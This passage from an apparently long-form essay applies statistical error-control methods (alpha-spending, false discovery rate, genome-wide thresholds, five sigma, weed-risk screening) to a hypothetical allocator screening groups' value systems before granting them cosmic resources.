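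Tian and Ramdas compared the methods in simulations with 1,000 tests, a 20% limit on total risk and 2,000 runs for each setting. In the allocator's terms, the share of acceptable claimants ranged from 10% to 90%. Every method kept within the risk limit. ADDIS-Spending had more power than plain alpha-spending in every setting, and more than methods that used only the discarding or only the adaptive step. Its advantage grew when more claimants were acceptable or when the abhorrent ones looked worse.

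The method still performs worse than simpler rules in some short series. Yao and colleagues extended it to trials that analyse each treatment several times, and simulated 15 treatments with a 5% limit. They compared it with a Bonferroni rule adapted to repeated analyses and with a design that plans every treatment's entry in advance. Both alternatives were set up with the total number of treatments known.

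| Share of treatments that work | Power, adaptive discarding | Power, adapted Bonferroni | Power, planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| 40% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| 60% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

When 40% of the treatments worked, adaptive discarding outperformed the adapted Bonferroni rule only if that rule had to allow for more than about 20 treatments. An allocator with a short, complete list of claimants may therefore do better by dividing its error budget equally. An allocator that doesn't know how many claimants will come has more to gain from adaptive discarding, especially if it expects most of them to be acceptable.

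The method also makes sabotage harder, because the allocator discards hopeless applications without using any of the error budget. A rival would have to submit claimants with middling evidence instead. But late claimants still have little chance of being accepted. If a tenth of the claimants are abhorrent, an acceptable claimant in millionth place has a chance of about 0.4%, up from 0.02%.

Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath prove in *The Online Closure Principle* (2023) that a single scheme can generate every online method that limits total risk. The allocator may include a claimant only if, for every group containing that claimant, the allocator can reject the hypothesis that all the group's members are abhorrent. The allocator needs to check only groups of claimants who have already arrived, provided that a rejected hypothesis stays rejected when later claimants join the group. Fischer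 and colleagues use the scheme to improve a version of ADDIS-Spending.

No such improvement can keep the standard constant forever. If abhorrent claimants keep coming and the errors are independent, their false-pass rates must add up to a finite total, as the error rates did in the earlier schedules. The allocator doesn't know in advance which claimants are abhorrent, so it has to become stricter with acceptable ones too.

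### When the evidence is related

Plain alpha-spending keeps total risk within the limit whether or not the evidence about different claimants is related. Adaptive discarding needs that evidence to be independent, because earlier results set the significance level of later tests. If the same misleading evidence makes ten abhorrent claimants look good, their low p-values use none of the budget, so it stays high while they pass one after another.

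If only claimants who arrive close together have related evidence, the allocator can assume the worst about its most recent results when it sets the next significance level. Tian and Ramdas include this adjustment, but it helps little if every assessment relies on the same theory of dangerous values.

Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath (2025), in *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, tested an older adaptive method, without the discarding step, on 1,000 strongly correlated tests. It exceeded its 5% limit by about 60% when few of the effects were real and by about 20% when many were. Their own method replaces the yes-or-no check of whether a p-value is small with a weight between 0 and 1, which they calculate from smaller samples drawn from the data or from a model fitted to the data. As the data for each test grow, the weight settles at a fixed value, so chance variation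 in one test affects the significance levels of the others less and less.

In simulations with 100 observations per test, the new methods stayed within the limit. One of them had almost as much power as the older adaptive method, while online fallback had far less. The mathematical guarantee holds for any finite number of tests as the data for each grow indefinitely, but not for an endless series. Jankovic and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because practically all real series are finite. For an allocator, getting enough data about each claimant is probably harder than keeping the number of tests finite.

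The choice of thresholds in adaptive discarding also affects the error rate. Yao and colleagues simulated 20 treatments that shared one control group, so an unlucky control group could make many treatments look effective at once. With cautious thresholds, the chance of any false finding stayed below 5%. With more extreme thresholds and all the treatments run at the same time, it reached 8.7%. They suggest estimating the correlations case by case, which trial designers can do because they know how many patients the comparisons share. An allocator might not know enough about how its mistakes are related to do the same.

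All these guarantees also assume accurate p-values. If some abhorrent claimants have learned to produce the same evidence as acceptable ones, the rate at which they pass may be far above the nominal level, however the allocator divides its error budget.

### Tolerating a few errors

Robertson (2022), in *Online error control for platform trials*, found that online methods were much less likely to produce any false finding than uncorrected tests, and had noticeably more power than the Bonferroni rule. An allocator that wants still more power can accept weaker error control.

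An allocator could limit the chance of making *k* or more errors. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) defines this goal and credits the definition to Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano. Tian and Ramdas point out that their methods limit the expected number of errors, so an allocator can reach this goal by multiplying its budget by *k*. This works because the chance of *k* or more errors is at most the expected number of errors divided by *k*.

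Setting *k* at 10 raises a 5% budget to 50%, or 0.5 expected errors. The thousandth claimant's level under alpha-spending rises to about 3 in 10 million, and an acceptable claimant's chance of getting in roughly doubles to 16%. If errors were independent, the allocator could allow about 5.4 expected errors and still keep the chance of ten or more at 5%. The limit of 0.5 is right when errors come in batches of ten.

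This goal suits a civilisation that could survive a few abhorrent groups, perhaps because each could harm only its own territory. Power still declines, because any fixed *k* gives a finite error budget for an endless queue.

The significance levels need not keep falling if the number of permitted errors grows with the number of inclusions. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed that researchers limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of errors among their findings. For the allocator, this is the expected proportion of inclusions that are wrongful. Under their procedure, the allocator ranks *n* claimants from the lowest p-value to the highest, finds the last rank *r* where the p-value is no more than *r*/*n* times the limit, and includes everyone up to that rank. With a 5% limit, if half the claimants get in, the cut-off is 2.5% whether there are a hundred claimants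 or a billion.

The allocator can't rank the p-values until it has all of them. For claimants who arrive one by one, Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced *alpha-investing* in 2008. As Aharoni and Rosset explain, the allocator starts with a pool of error budget that shrinks after each refusal and grows after each inclusion. With a 5% limit, the pool typically starts at 4.75%. A refusal after a test at the 1% level reduces it by 1.01 percentage points, and an inclusion adds at most 5 points. One inclusion can therefore offset almost five such refusals, and an allocator that regularly finds acceptable claimants need never run out of budget.

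Alpha-investing limits the expected number of errors divided by the sum of the expected number of inclusions and a constant. This quantity differs slightly from the false discovery rate. According to *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), alpha-investing is not generally guaranteed to limit the false discovery rate.

A 5% false discovery rate permits about 50,000 wrongful inclusions in a million. That can be a reasonable trade-off in genetics, where Aharoni and Rosset say that a single study may run about a million tests. A false lead wastes a follow-up experiment, which will probably expose the mistake. Trials meant to confirm that a treatment works must usually limit the chance of any false finding, as Yao and colleagues note. If one wrongful inclusion would ruin everything, it is a mistake to limit only the proportion, because 50,000 disasters in a million inclusions are no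 better than 50,000 in a hundred thousand.

If losses add up, it makes more sense to limit the proportion of inclusions that are mistaken, but 5% is far too high for the stakes considered earlier. If *L* is a thousand times *B*, a million inclusions with a 5% error rate would gain 950,000*B* and lose 50 million *B*. Even an error rate of about 0.1%, equal to the inclusion threshold, would only break even.

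Averages also hide the worst cases. If 9,999 claimants are certainly acceptable, an allocator with a 0.1% limit could add one that is certainly abhorrent and have an error rate of only 0.01%. An abhorrent group could exploit this by encouraging many harmless groups to apply. Alpha-investing would also increase the error budget with each harmless inclusion, allowing the allocator to include more doubtful claimants. Recruiting harmless groups would not help an abhorrent group pass an inclusion threshold, because the threshold applies to each claimant separately.

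### How aviation divides its tolerance for accidents

Aircraft designers divide an error budget much as the Bonferroni rule does. The International Federation of Airworthiness's derivation assumes that aircraft systems cause 10% of accidents, or about four per 10 million flight hours. The safety objective was stricter, at less than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 *failure conditions* that could each cause a fatal accident, each may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

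The division works because designers can list the failure conditions before the aircraft flies, though a cause that nobody listed gets no share of the budget. If there were 1,000 conditions, the limit for each would have to be 10⁻¹⁰.

The budget also applies afresh to every hour of flight. A fleet that flew 100 million hours at the target rate would have ten accidents from aircraft systems on average, with only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none. The aviation industry accepts this because each accident destroys one aircraft and the rest of the fleet keeps flying. An allocator could likewise set a constant risk for every million years so that late claimants would not face ever stricter tests, but its total risk would approach certainty over time.

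## Whether better evidence can keep pace with a stricter threshold

An allocator with a fixed limit on total risk has to test each claimant more strictly as the number of claimants grows. The stricter test shuts out more acceptable claimants only if the allocator knows no more about each one than before. With more evidence, it might apply a much stricter test and still include nearly all the acceptable claimants. How much more evidence it needs depends on whether evidence can keep accumulating without limit.

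### How far the cut-off moves

In the earlier example of screening scores, the bell curve for acceptable claimants was centred 4 standard deviations above the one for abhorrent claimants. Now let that gap be *s* standard deviations, where better evidence gives a larger *s*. The allocator includes everyone who scores above a cut-off and wants total risk to stay under 1% even if every claimant is abhorrent. With *N* claimants, the false-pass rate can then be at most 0.01/*N*. The table gives the cut-off in standard deviations above the average abhorrent score.

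| Claimants | Highest false-pass rate | Cut-off | Acceptable claimants included, *s* = 5 | Acceptable claimants included, *s* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 77% | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 27% | 99.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 6.7 | 4% | 90% |
| 10²² | 1 in 10²⁴ | 10.2 | 0.00001% | 1.4% |

A billion claimants are enough to make the allocator exclude nearly all of them when *s* is 5, but when *s* is 8 it still includes nine in ten acceptable claimants.

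The cut-off rises slowly with the number of claimants, *N*, because the tail of a bell curve thins out fast. The chance of scoring more than *z* standard deviations above the average is roughly e^(−*z*²/2), divided by *z* × √(2π). Setting this equal to 0.01/*N* and ignoring the divisor gives a cut-off of about √(2 ln(100*N*)), which for large *N* grows like √(2 ln *N*). For a billion claimants, this approximation gives 7.1, slightly above the exact figure of 6.7. Going from a billion claimants to ten billion raises the exact cut-off by only 0.33.

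If the score averages many independent observations, *s* grows with the square root of their number. To include 90% of acceptable claimants, the allocator needs *s* to be about 3.6 for one claimant and 8.0 for a billion, which takes about five times as many observations of each claimant. For 10²² claimants, roughly one for every star within reach, it takes about ten times as many as for a single claimant. In the earlier example of a shrinking error budget, the allocator would need about six times as many observations of the millionth claimant as of the first to give both the same chance of inclusion.

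But an *s* of 8 requires very strong evidence. A typical acceptable claimant's score would have to be about 80 trillion times as likely to come from an acceptable claimant as from an abhorrent one. Even an *s* of 5 requires a ratio of about 270,000 to 1. It is unclear whether evidence about values could be that strong, but other fields have met very strict thresholds by collecting more data.

### A million tests on the genome

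Geneticists look for the inherited part of a trait by comparing many people's DNA at a huge number of places and testing each place for a link to the trait. At the usual 5% level, a million such tests would give about 50,000 false findings. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that the standard threshold is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million. A million is the estimated number of effectively independent tests, since neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* derives a similar number from about 150 independent tests in every 500,000 letters of the genome.

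An influential 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium used a looser threshold, derived in a different way. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, the consortium assumed odds of 1 to 100,000 that a given variant mattered and a 50% chance of detecting one that did. It wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real, which required a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This reasoning limits the error rate for each finding, much as an inclusion threshold does. The consortium reported 21 links, and other researchers have replicated virtually all of them. The field then adopted a threshold ten times stricter and continued to find more links.

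Research on depression shows how much sample size matters. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* (Flint, 2023) lists nine studies up to 2013, none of which found a link at the required level. Later studies were much larger. The 2025 row comes from *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), which found 697 associations in 635 regions of the genome.

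| Year | People with depression in the study | Regions found |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 9,240 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75,607 | 17 |
| 2018 | 135,458 | 44 |
| 2021 | 366,434 | 178 |
| 2025 | 688,808 | 635 |

Height followed the same course. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three studies, with over 50,000 samples between them, found 54 regions, and that a later one with over 180,000 found 180. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) used 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants, a figure given in *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*.

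The strict threshold explains only a small part of the growth in sample sizes. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, a study that runs a million tests needs about five times as many people as a study that runs one. The rest of the growth let studies detect ever weaker effects.

Better evidence can also substitute for more of it. In 2015 a study of 5,303 Chinese women with recurrent depression found two regions, after the larger 2013 study had found none. An Icelandic team got more out of a fixed error allowance by dividing it unevenly among variants. *Genetic architecture of band neutrophil fraction in Iceland* tested about 34 million variants, with a threshold of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the few thousand most likely to matter and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the 27 million least likely to. Multiplying each threshold by the number of variants in its class and adding the results gives 5%.

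### Five sigma

Particle physicists search for new particles by looking for bumps in a graph, but a bump can arise by chance. By convention, they claim a discovery only at *five sigma*, an excess five standard deviations above what known physics predicts. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large at a given point on the graph about once in 3.5 million tries.

The more places physicists search, the more likely they are to find a fluke somewhere, which they call the *look-elsewhere effect*. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the case for five sigma to a 1968 survey by the physicist Rosenfeld. He estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, so physicists should expect several four-sigma flukes every year. At five sigma, they should expect one about every 35 years.

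The ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson at a significance of 5.9 sigma. ATLAS had searched a wide range of possible masses, which made a fluke about a hundred times more likely, but correcting for this lowered the significance by only 0.8 sigma, to 5.1. Weaker signals have sometimes disappeared with more data. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) reports that this happened after ATLAS and a second experiment, CMS, saw bumps of 3.9 and 3.4 sigma, respectively, at the same mass.

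Physicists face a similar problem in deciding what counts as one decision. Grosso and colleagues describe how a graduate student might correct for one search, the head of a programme for all its searches, and the director of a laboratory for every analysis at every experiment. Nobody formally makes the widest correction, and the high threshold serves as a safety margin. An allocator with excellent evidence could also use a high threshold this way. If it planned for a billion claimants and only a million came, then with *s* at 8 it would include 90% of the acceptable ones instead of the 99% it could have included.

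The margin protects against chance but not against a mistake in the method. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) warns that a systematic error nobody has allowed for can produce a false discovery of any strength. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) notes that if such errors dominate a measurement and are twice as large as physicists estimated, a four-sigma effect is really a two-sigma one. It adds that statisticians make fun of the rule because nobody knows any probability distribution accurately so far into its tails.

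If an allocator underestimated the spread of abhorrent scores by half, its cut-off of 6.7 standard deviations would really be 3.35. About 1 in 2,500 abhorrent claimants would then pass, when the allocator expected 1 in 100 billion. With a billion claimants, about 400,000 abhorrent ones would get in if all were abhorrent, and about 4,000 if 1% were.

### Evidence with a ceiling

The two-curve model sets no limit on how many times likelier an acceptable claimant can be than an abhorrent one to get a very high score. Suppose instead that there is a ceiling *R*, so that an acceptable claimant is at most *R* times as likely as an abhorrent one to produce even the best evidence.

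Suppose *R* is 1,000 and 1% of claimants are abhorrent. Before any evidence, the odds that a claimant is acceptable are 99 to 1. The best possible evidence multiplies those odds by 1,000, to 99,000 to 1, so even a claimant with that evidence has a 1 in 99,001 chance of being abhorrent. If the allocator limits total risk to 1% and divides it equally among *N* inclusions, each may carry a risk of at most 0.01/*N*. A claimant with the best evidence meets that standard only if *N* is at most 0.01 × 99,001, or about 990. If *N* is larger, nobody qualifies. The allocator can include 990 claimants and stop, but with a billion applicants, that still excludes nearly everyone.

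| Abhorrent share of claimants | Most inclusions, *R* = 1,000 | Most inclusions, *R* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 9.99 million |
| 1% | 990 | 990,000 |
| 10% | 90 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 10,000 |

The cap rises in proportion to *R*. To include a billion claimants when 1% are abhorrent, the allocator would need evidence of about a billion to one.

Better evidence can keep pace with a stricter threshold because the strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Two independent checks that each favour a claimant by 1,000 to 1 together favour it by a million to 1, and three favour it by a billion to 1. This is why a modest number of extra observations can meet a much stricter threshold in the two-curve model. But *R* has a ceiling when further observations stop being independent of the earlier ones.

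Correlated errors can also limit *s* without capping *R*. Suppose a single observation separates the two curves by one standard deviation, and the errors in any two observations have a correlation of 0.04. Twenty-five observations would bring *s* to 5 if their errors were independent, but with this correlation they bring it to only about 3.6, and no number of observations can bring it above 5. The *s* = 5 column of the first table shows that the allocator would then include at most 4% of acceptable claimants when there were a billion. Asking a group's leaders the same kind of question a thousand times is likely to produce observations with correlated errors.

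### Why evidence about values may have a ceiling

Genes and particles don't try to pass the test, but an abhorrent group that wants a galaxy has a strong reason to behave like an acceptable one while the allocator is watching. If one abhorrent group in a thousand can imitate an acceptable group perfectly, *R* cannot exceed 1,000, even if the allocator collects enough evidence to expose all the others. Among a billion claimants of whom 1% are abhorrent, 10,000 would be perfect imitators.

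The proportion of groups that can pass by imitation depends on the test. Decent treatment of prisoners and animals over many generations is much harder to fake than a declaration of values. The proportion could also rise once groups learn what the allocator looks for, since a group that failed at first might pass after studying those that succeeded.

A second difficulty is that values can drift, as Ord warns, and even perfect knowledge of a claimant's present values would not remove that risk. If each included group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning abhorrent at some point while it holds its share, a 1% limit on total risk allows at most about a hundred permanent inclusions. The allocator would have to study how stable value systems are, as well as what they contain.

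A third difficulty is that the allocator has no past cases to check its method against. Geneticists can repeat a study with new people, and physicists can simulate what their graphs would look like if there were no new particle. An allocator could try its test on groups already known to be abhorrent. If it tested 3,000 of them and none passed, it could be 95% confident that the false-pass rate was below 0.1%, which would support an *R* of about 1,000. But history probably doesn't contain that many well-documented groups that everyone would agree were abhorrent. The chance that the method itself is flawed, discussed earlier, also limits *R*.

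An allocator could test its judges by hiding invented abhorrent claimants among the real applicants and counting how many the judges let through. Physicists have used a similar test. Grosso and colleagues recount how a program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first time anyone used it, the experimenter judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. The allocator's test would measure how well its judges detect the kinds of deception that the people inventing the claimants thought of.

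The last difficulty is disagreement about what counts as abhorrent. More data does not help much if the label is wrong, as may have happened in the genetics of depression. Flint argues that the studies grew so large by replacing clinical interviews with one or two simple questions, and that more than half of the people such questions identify don't have the disorder. He thinks most of the genetic regions found are linked to low mood in general and to neuroticism, a personality trait. The 2025 study found little sign of this. The effects in 569 of the 570 regions it checked did not differ detectably between ways of identifying depression, and the genetic correlations between those ways ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. But only 4% of its effective sample came from interviews, so it may have been unlikely to detect a difference. Flint had also pointed out that such correlations prove little, because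 depression has a genetic correlation of about 0.7 with neuroticism.

The allocator may know the facts about a claimant and still be unsure of the verdict, as with the kind-hearted people who would fill a galaxy with wildlife. If there is a 1% chance that this is a grave harm, watching the group for longer won't lower that figure, though moral argument might. All groups with the same plan share this risk of error, because either all of them are abhorrent or none is. An allocator with a threshold of 0.1% would therefore refuse even the first such group. The risks from imitators and from groups whose values change are more likely to be separate from one group to the next.

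### What a long trial could add

The evidence about values available when a group applies therefore looks much more like the case with a ceiling. But the ceiling could rise if the allocator can wait. Over thousands of years, it could watch how a group treats those in its power, whether its members may leave, and whether its promises survive a change of leaders. People who have left can describe what the leaders would prefer to hide. The allocator could also stage opportunities for cruelty that seem unobserved, and learn from how the groups it had already included turned out.

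Imitators also become rarer over time. Suppose, for illustration, that in every century a tenth of the remaining imitators reveal themselves or come to hold the values they were faking. After about 13,000 years, only one in a million would be left. If *R* began at 1,000, it would have risen to about a billion, enough for a billion inclusions when 1% of claimants are abhorrent. At a loss of three galaxies a year, waiting that long would put about 40,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of range.

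Waiting gives an abhorrent claimant more chances to have a lucky run, but this matters little. If the allocator keeps adding observations to one record and checks it continually, the highest score that chance produces grows only as √(2 ln ln *n*), where *n* is the number of observations. Grosso and colleagues give this formula for physicists who repeatedly check a growing dataset. For a billion observations, it comes to about 2.5 standard deviations.

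The calculation for imitators assumes they are all equally likely to slip. If one abhorrent group in a million never would, *R* could not rise above a million however long the trial lasted, and the cap would be 990,000 inclusions. A trial can also reveal only so much about a group that has never had much power. Some groups might behave well for 13,000 years because their neighbours could punish them, without planning any deception. Neither they nor the allocator would know what they would do with a galaxy of their own.

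## The price of excluding nearly everyone, and ways to limit harm without it

An allocator that cannot get evidence strong enough to meet its threshold may refuse every value system. This prevents wrongful inclusions but leads to wrongful exclusions.

### Counting wrongful exclusions

If a million claimants apply and 1% of them are abhorrent, refusing them all prevents 10,000 wrongful inclusions but causes 990,000 wrongful exclusions, or 99 for each wrongful inclusion prevented. If losses add up, refusing everyone is better than including everyone only when *L* is more than 99 times *B*.

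Refusing everyone looks worse when compared with screening. The screen in the opening example would let in 100 abhorrent claimants and 891,000 acceptable ones. Refusing everyone instead would prevent those 100 wrongful inclusions but add 891,000 wrongful exclusions, which is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 8,910 times *B*.

A limit on total risk counts only wrongful inclusions, so it leaves out the harm of excluding acceptable claimants. Suppose an allocator instead wanted at most a 1% chance of wrongly excluding even one claimant. With 990,000 acceptable claimants, the chance of refusing each one could be at most about 1 in 99 million, so the allocator would have to include nearly everybody. It could not meet both this limit and the limit on wrongful inclusions without almost perfect evidence.

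Small chances of something very good also add up. Suppose one group in a thousand would put its share to a far better use than the others. An allocator that includes ten groups has a 1% chance of including at least one such group, and one that includes a thousand has a 63% chance. Forethought similarly warns that if power is concentrated in a few people, the correct moral view is less likely to be among theirs. Its case for moral trade covers views that as few as one person in a million might hold. Ten groups chosen at random, each with a single view, would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a view that rare.

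The loss from refusing claimants also depends on how long the refusal lasts. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies move out of range each year, so waiting a million years for better evidence would lose about 0.015% of them. A permanent refusal gives up everything that acceptable claimants would have done with all 20 billion. Postponing a decision is therefore much easier to justify than refusing for good, provided that someone trustworthy looks after the resources in the meantime.

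### The judges' own values

If the judges refuse to share resources, they must either keep them or stop everyone else from taking them, and guarding 20 billion galaxies would take enormous power. A policy of excluding everyone therefore still includes one claimant, the judges, whose values nobody has screened.

Suppose claimants are included only if their chance of holding abhorrent values is at most one in 100,000, and the judges' own chance is 1%. The judges' risk is 1,000 times the threshold, yet they now control everything. They could include about a thousand independent claimants at the threshold before the total risk from those claimants matched their own.

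If the judges would use a refused share themselves, they should compare the claimant with themselves. Suppose both would do equal good if acceptable and equal harm if abhorrent, and that harm is proportional to the share. If the judges have a 1% chance of being abhorrent, the claimant is the better holder whenever its own chance is below 1%. That threshold is a thousand times looser than one in 100,000. But if a small share is enough to do the worst harm, giving shares away adds the claimants' risks to the judges' own.

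Judges with abhorrent values would also make bad decisions about others. If they admitted mainly groups like themselves, each inclusion would have nearly a 1% chance of being wrongful, however strict the official standard was. The formula for a possibly flawed safety argument applies here, with the judges as the possible flaw.

Even if the judges know their own intentions better than any claimant's, 1% may not be too high, because kind people might fill a galaxy with suffering wildlife, and the judges' successors might have other intentions. MacAskill thinks people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In his view, this plausibly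 means that many moral viewpoints can flourish and many futures remain open.

Several judging bodies would be safer than one. If a claimant needs approval from three bodies, each with an independent 1% chance of being abhorrent, the chance that all three are abhorrent is one in a million. But if each body independently refuses 10% of acceptable claimants by mistake, together they refuse 27%. Bodies that share an education or an ideology would also be less independent than this calculation assumes.

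### One holder or many

An allocator unsure of its own judgment might divide the cosmos among many holders. The table is based on equal shares and an independent 1% chance that each holder is abhorrent.

| Number of holders | Expected part of the cosmos in abhorrent hands | Chance of at least one abhorrent holder | Chance that abhorrent holders have more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
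| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% | Practically zero |

As before, if harm is proportional to the share, dividing the cosmos doesn't change the expected harm. If any share is enough for the worst harm, a single holder is safest. Ten holders would match it only if each had about a 0.1% chance of being abhorrent. If the worst harm requires controlling more than half the cosmos, for instance to conquer the rest, ten holders are far safer than one.

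These comparisons also assume that the cosmos stays divided. Suppose a thousand holders fight until one has everything, and each abhorrent holder is ten times as likely to win as each acceptable one. The chance that an abhorrent holder wins is about 9%, compared with a 1% chance of an abhorrent holder having everything if the judges had kept it all.

### Screening imported plants

Governments face a smaller version of the allocator's problem when they decide which new plants importers may bring in. Few of the many candidates become harmful weeds, but those that do are hard to remove.

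Australia excludes plants by default, using a "permitted list" at its border, according to *Stopping weed invasions* (2009), a fact sheet from the Invasive Species Council, an advocacy group. Since 1997 the country has required an assessment of every new plant. *Relationship of alien species continues in a foreign land* explains that assessors answer up to 49 questions about a plant's biology, ecology and history, and each answer scores between −3 and 5 points. Plants that score below 1 may come in, and those that score above 6 may not. Those in between need further evaluation, so assessors do not have to answer yes or no in every doubtful case.

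According to IATP, an American policy institute, 25,360 foreign plant species have entered Australia, and 1,366 of them (about 5.4%) have become invasive and caused economic harm. *Historical aspects of commercial weed invasions in Australia* (2011), from EPPO, the European and Mediterranean plant protection body, gives the same number of weeds but a slightly lower total of 25,160.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as harm. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the WRA system* says about 3,300 introduced species have established themselves in the wild, but state and territory laws list only about 500 as noxious. Those are about 13% and 2% of the roughly 26,000 exotic species. Allocators who could not agree on what makes a value system abhorrent would have similar trouble estimating how common abhorrent claimants are.

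### When to ignore a warning

*Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale 2010) restates an argument that Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune published in 1999 for sometimes ignoring pest risk assessments. When weeds are rare, a small error rate among the many harmless plants produces more false alarms than correct warnings. Whether to heed a warning then depends on how the harm from letting in a pest compares with the loss from excluding a useful plant.

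Suppose 1% of plants are weeds and a screen classifies 90% of weeds and 90% of harmless plants correctly. Out of 1,000 plants, it flags 9 weeds and 99 harmless plants. An importing country should refuse the flagged plants only if letting in a weed does at least 11 times as much harm as refusing a harmless plant. If only one plant in a thousand is a weed, letting one in has to do at least 111 times as much harm.

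*The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* reports that Smith and his coauthors also suggested the *likelihood ratio*, a measure that does not depend on how common weeds are. It is the proportion of weeds that the screen rejects divided by the proportion of harmless plants that it rejects. A ratio of one means that a rejection gives no information about whether a plant is a weed.

*Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017), a set of slides from the California Invasive Plant Council, puts the trade benefit of a new plant at $281,000 to $410,000 and the loss from an invasion at $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Dividing the benefit by the loss gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 4%. If weeds bring the same trade benefit as other plants, the net loss from admitting a weed is about 22 times the benefit of admitting a harmless plant.

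With those costs, a warning is worth heeding only if its likelihood ratio is above 4.5 when 1% of plants are weeds, or above 45 when 0.1% are. The screen in the slides rejects 59% of weeds and 23% of harmless plants, so its ratio is about 2.6, and an importing country should ignore its warnings at either rate. The PRE tool had a ratio of 5.84 in tests that counted doubtful cases as rejections, so its warnings are worth heeding at 1% but not at 0.1%.

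### Whether screening pays

In December 2006 Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff published a study that found net economic benefits from Australia's plant-screening programme. The study addressed the worry, described in *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), that screening would keep out many useful plants for every invader it caught. The Australian method was nearly 90% accurate.

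*More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* (O'Donnell, 2006) reports that the ornamental plant industry is worth about $4 billion, including about $2.5 billion from imported plants. Invasive plants cause just over $2 billion of damage, while screening costs less than $300,000. The damage estimate mostly covers herbicides and leaves out environmental harm, so it probably understates the benefits of screening. Because eradication rarely succeeds, the researchers projected the benefits over periods from 10 to 500 years, and screening paid off under all reasonable assumptions. In a model of the Australian trade, screening paid off only when it was more than about 70% accurate.

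The table applies the Australian rate of 5.4% and the American costs to 1,000 plants. It assumes that losses add up and ignores the small cost of the assessments.

| Policy | Weeds admitted | Harmless plants refused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every plant | 54 | 0 | −242*B* |
| Refuse every plant | 0 | 946 | 0 |
| Reject 59% of weeds and 23% of harmless plants | 22 | 218 | 241*B* |
| Reject 90% of weeds and 10% of harmless plants | 5 | 95 | 733*B* |

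Without a screen, the country should refuse every plant, because the average risk of 5.4% is above the acceptable 4%. Even the weaker screen makes it worthwhile to admit three-quarters of them. *Screening horticultural imports*, from the University of Georgia team that developed the American model, estimates that the model brings a net benefit of at least $80,000 to $140,000 for each species assessed.

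This success doesn't carry over to an allocator facing much higher stakes. The better screen in the table is worth using only if the harm from a weed is less than about 158 times the benefit of a harmless plant. If *L* is 1,000 times *B*, the 0.6% risk among the plants that pass is about six times the threshold, so the allocator should refuse everyone. Two independent checks of the same quality would reduce the risk among plants that pass both to 0.07%, which is low enough, but they would also refuse 19% of the harmless plants.

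Lonsdale doubts that the screens are as accurate as their developers believe. People often test a screen on the same plants they used to design it, and those may include far too many extreme pests. They may also already know which plants are weeds when they answer the screen's questions. Some plants take hundreds of years to become invasive, so one that passes as harmless today may still be a weed. Invasive plants also look different in their new countries, where they have escaped the pests and diseases that hold them back at home. An allocator would have the same difficulty judging groups that neighbours have always kept in check.

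Including some claimants can be worse than including everyone or no one. Simpson (2008), in *Preventing Biological Invasions*, warns that the usual economic advice, to restrict trade until marginal costs and benefits balance, relies on an assumption about how damage grows that may not hold for invasions, and contrasts aggressive action with doing nothing. Suppose each inclusion has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 5,000*B*, that the disaster can happen only once, and that it leaves the gains from other inclusions intact. With 1,600 inclusions, the allocator should expect to lose about 2,400*B*. With 10,000, it should expect to gain about 5,000*B*, because the disaster has almost certainly happened already and further inclusions add only gains. Its best policy is to include everyone if there are more than about 5,000 claimants, and nobody if there are fewer.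 This conclusion assumes that a second disaster would do no further harm, which is implausible if the disaster is a galaxy of torment.

### Banning particular acts

The allocator could forbid certain acts, such as creating minds in order to torment them, and enforce the ban on everyone. It would not have to predict which groups were dangerous or refuse acceptable groups, most of which would lose little by obeying the ban.

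If a ban prevents 99% of the harm that each abhorrent group would do, *L* falls to a hundredth of its former size. If *L* was 1,000*B*, the inclusion threshold then rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If the ban instead stops 99% of such groups completely and has no effect on the rest, *L* stays the same, but the chance that a claimant would use its share to do grave harm falls to a hundredth of what it was.

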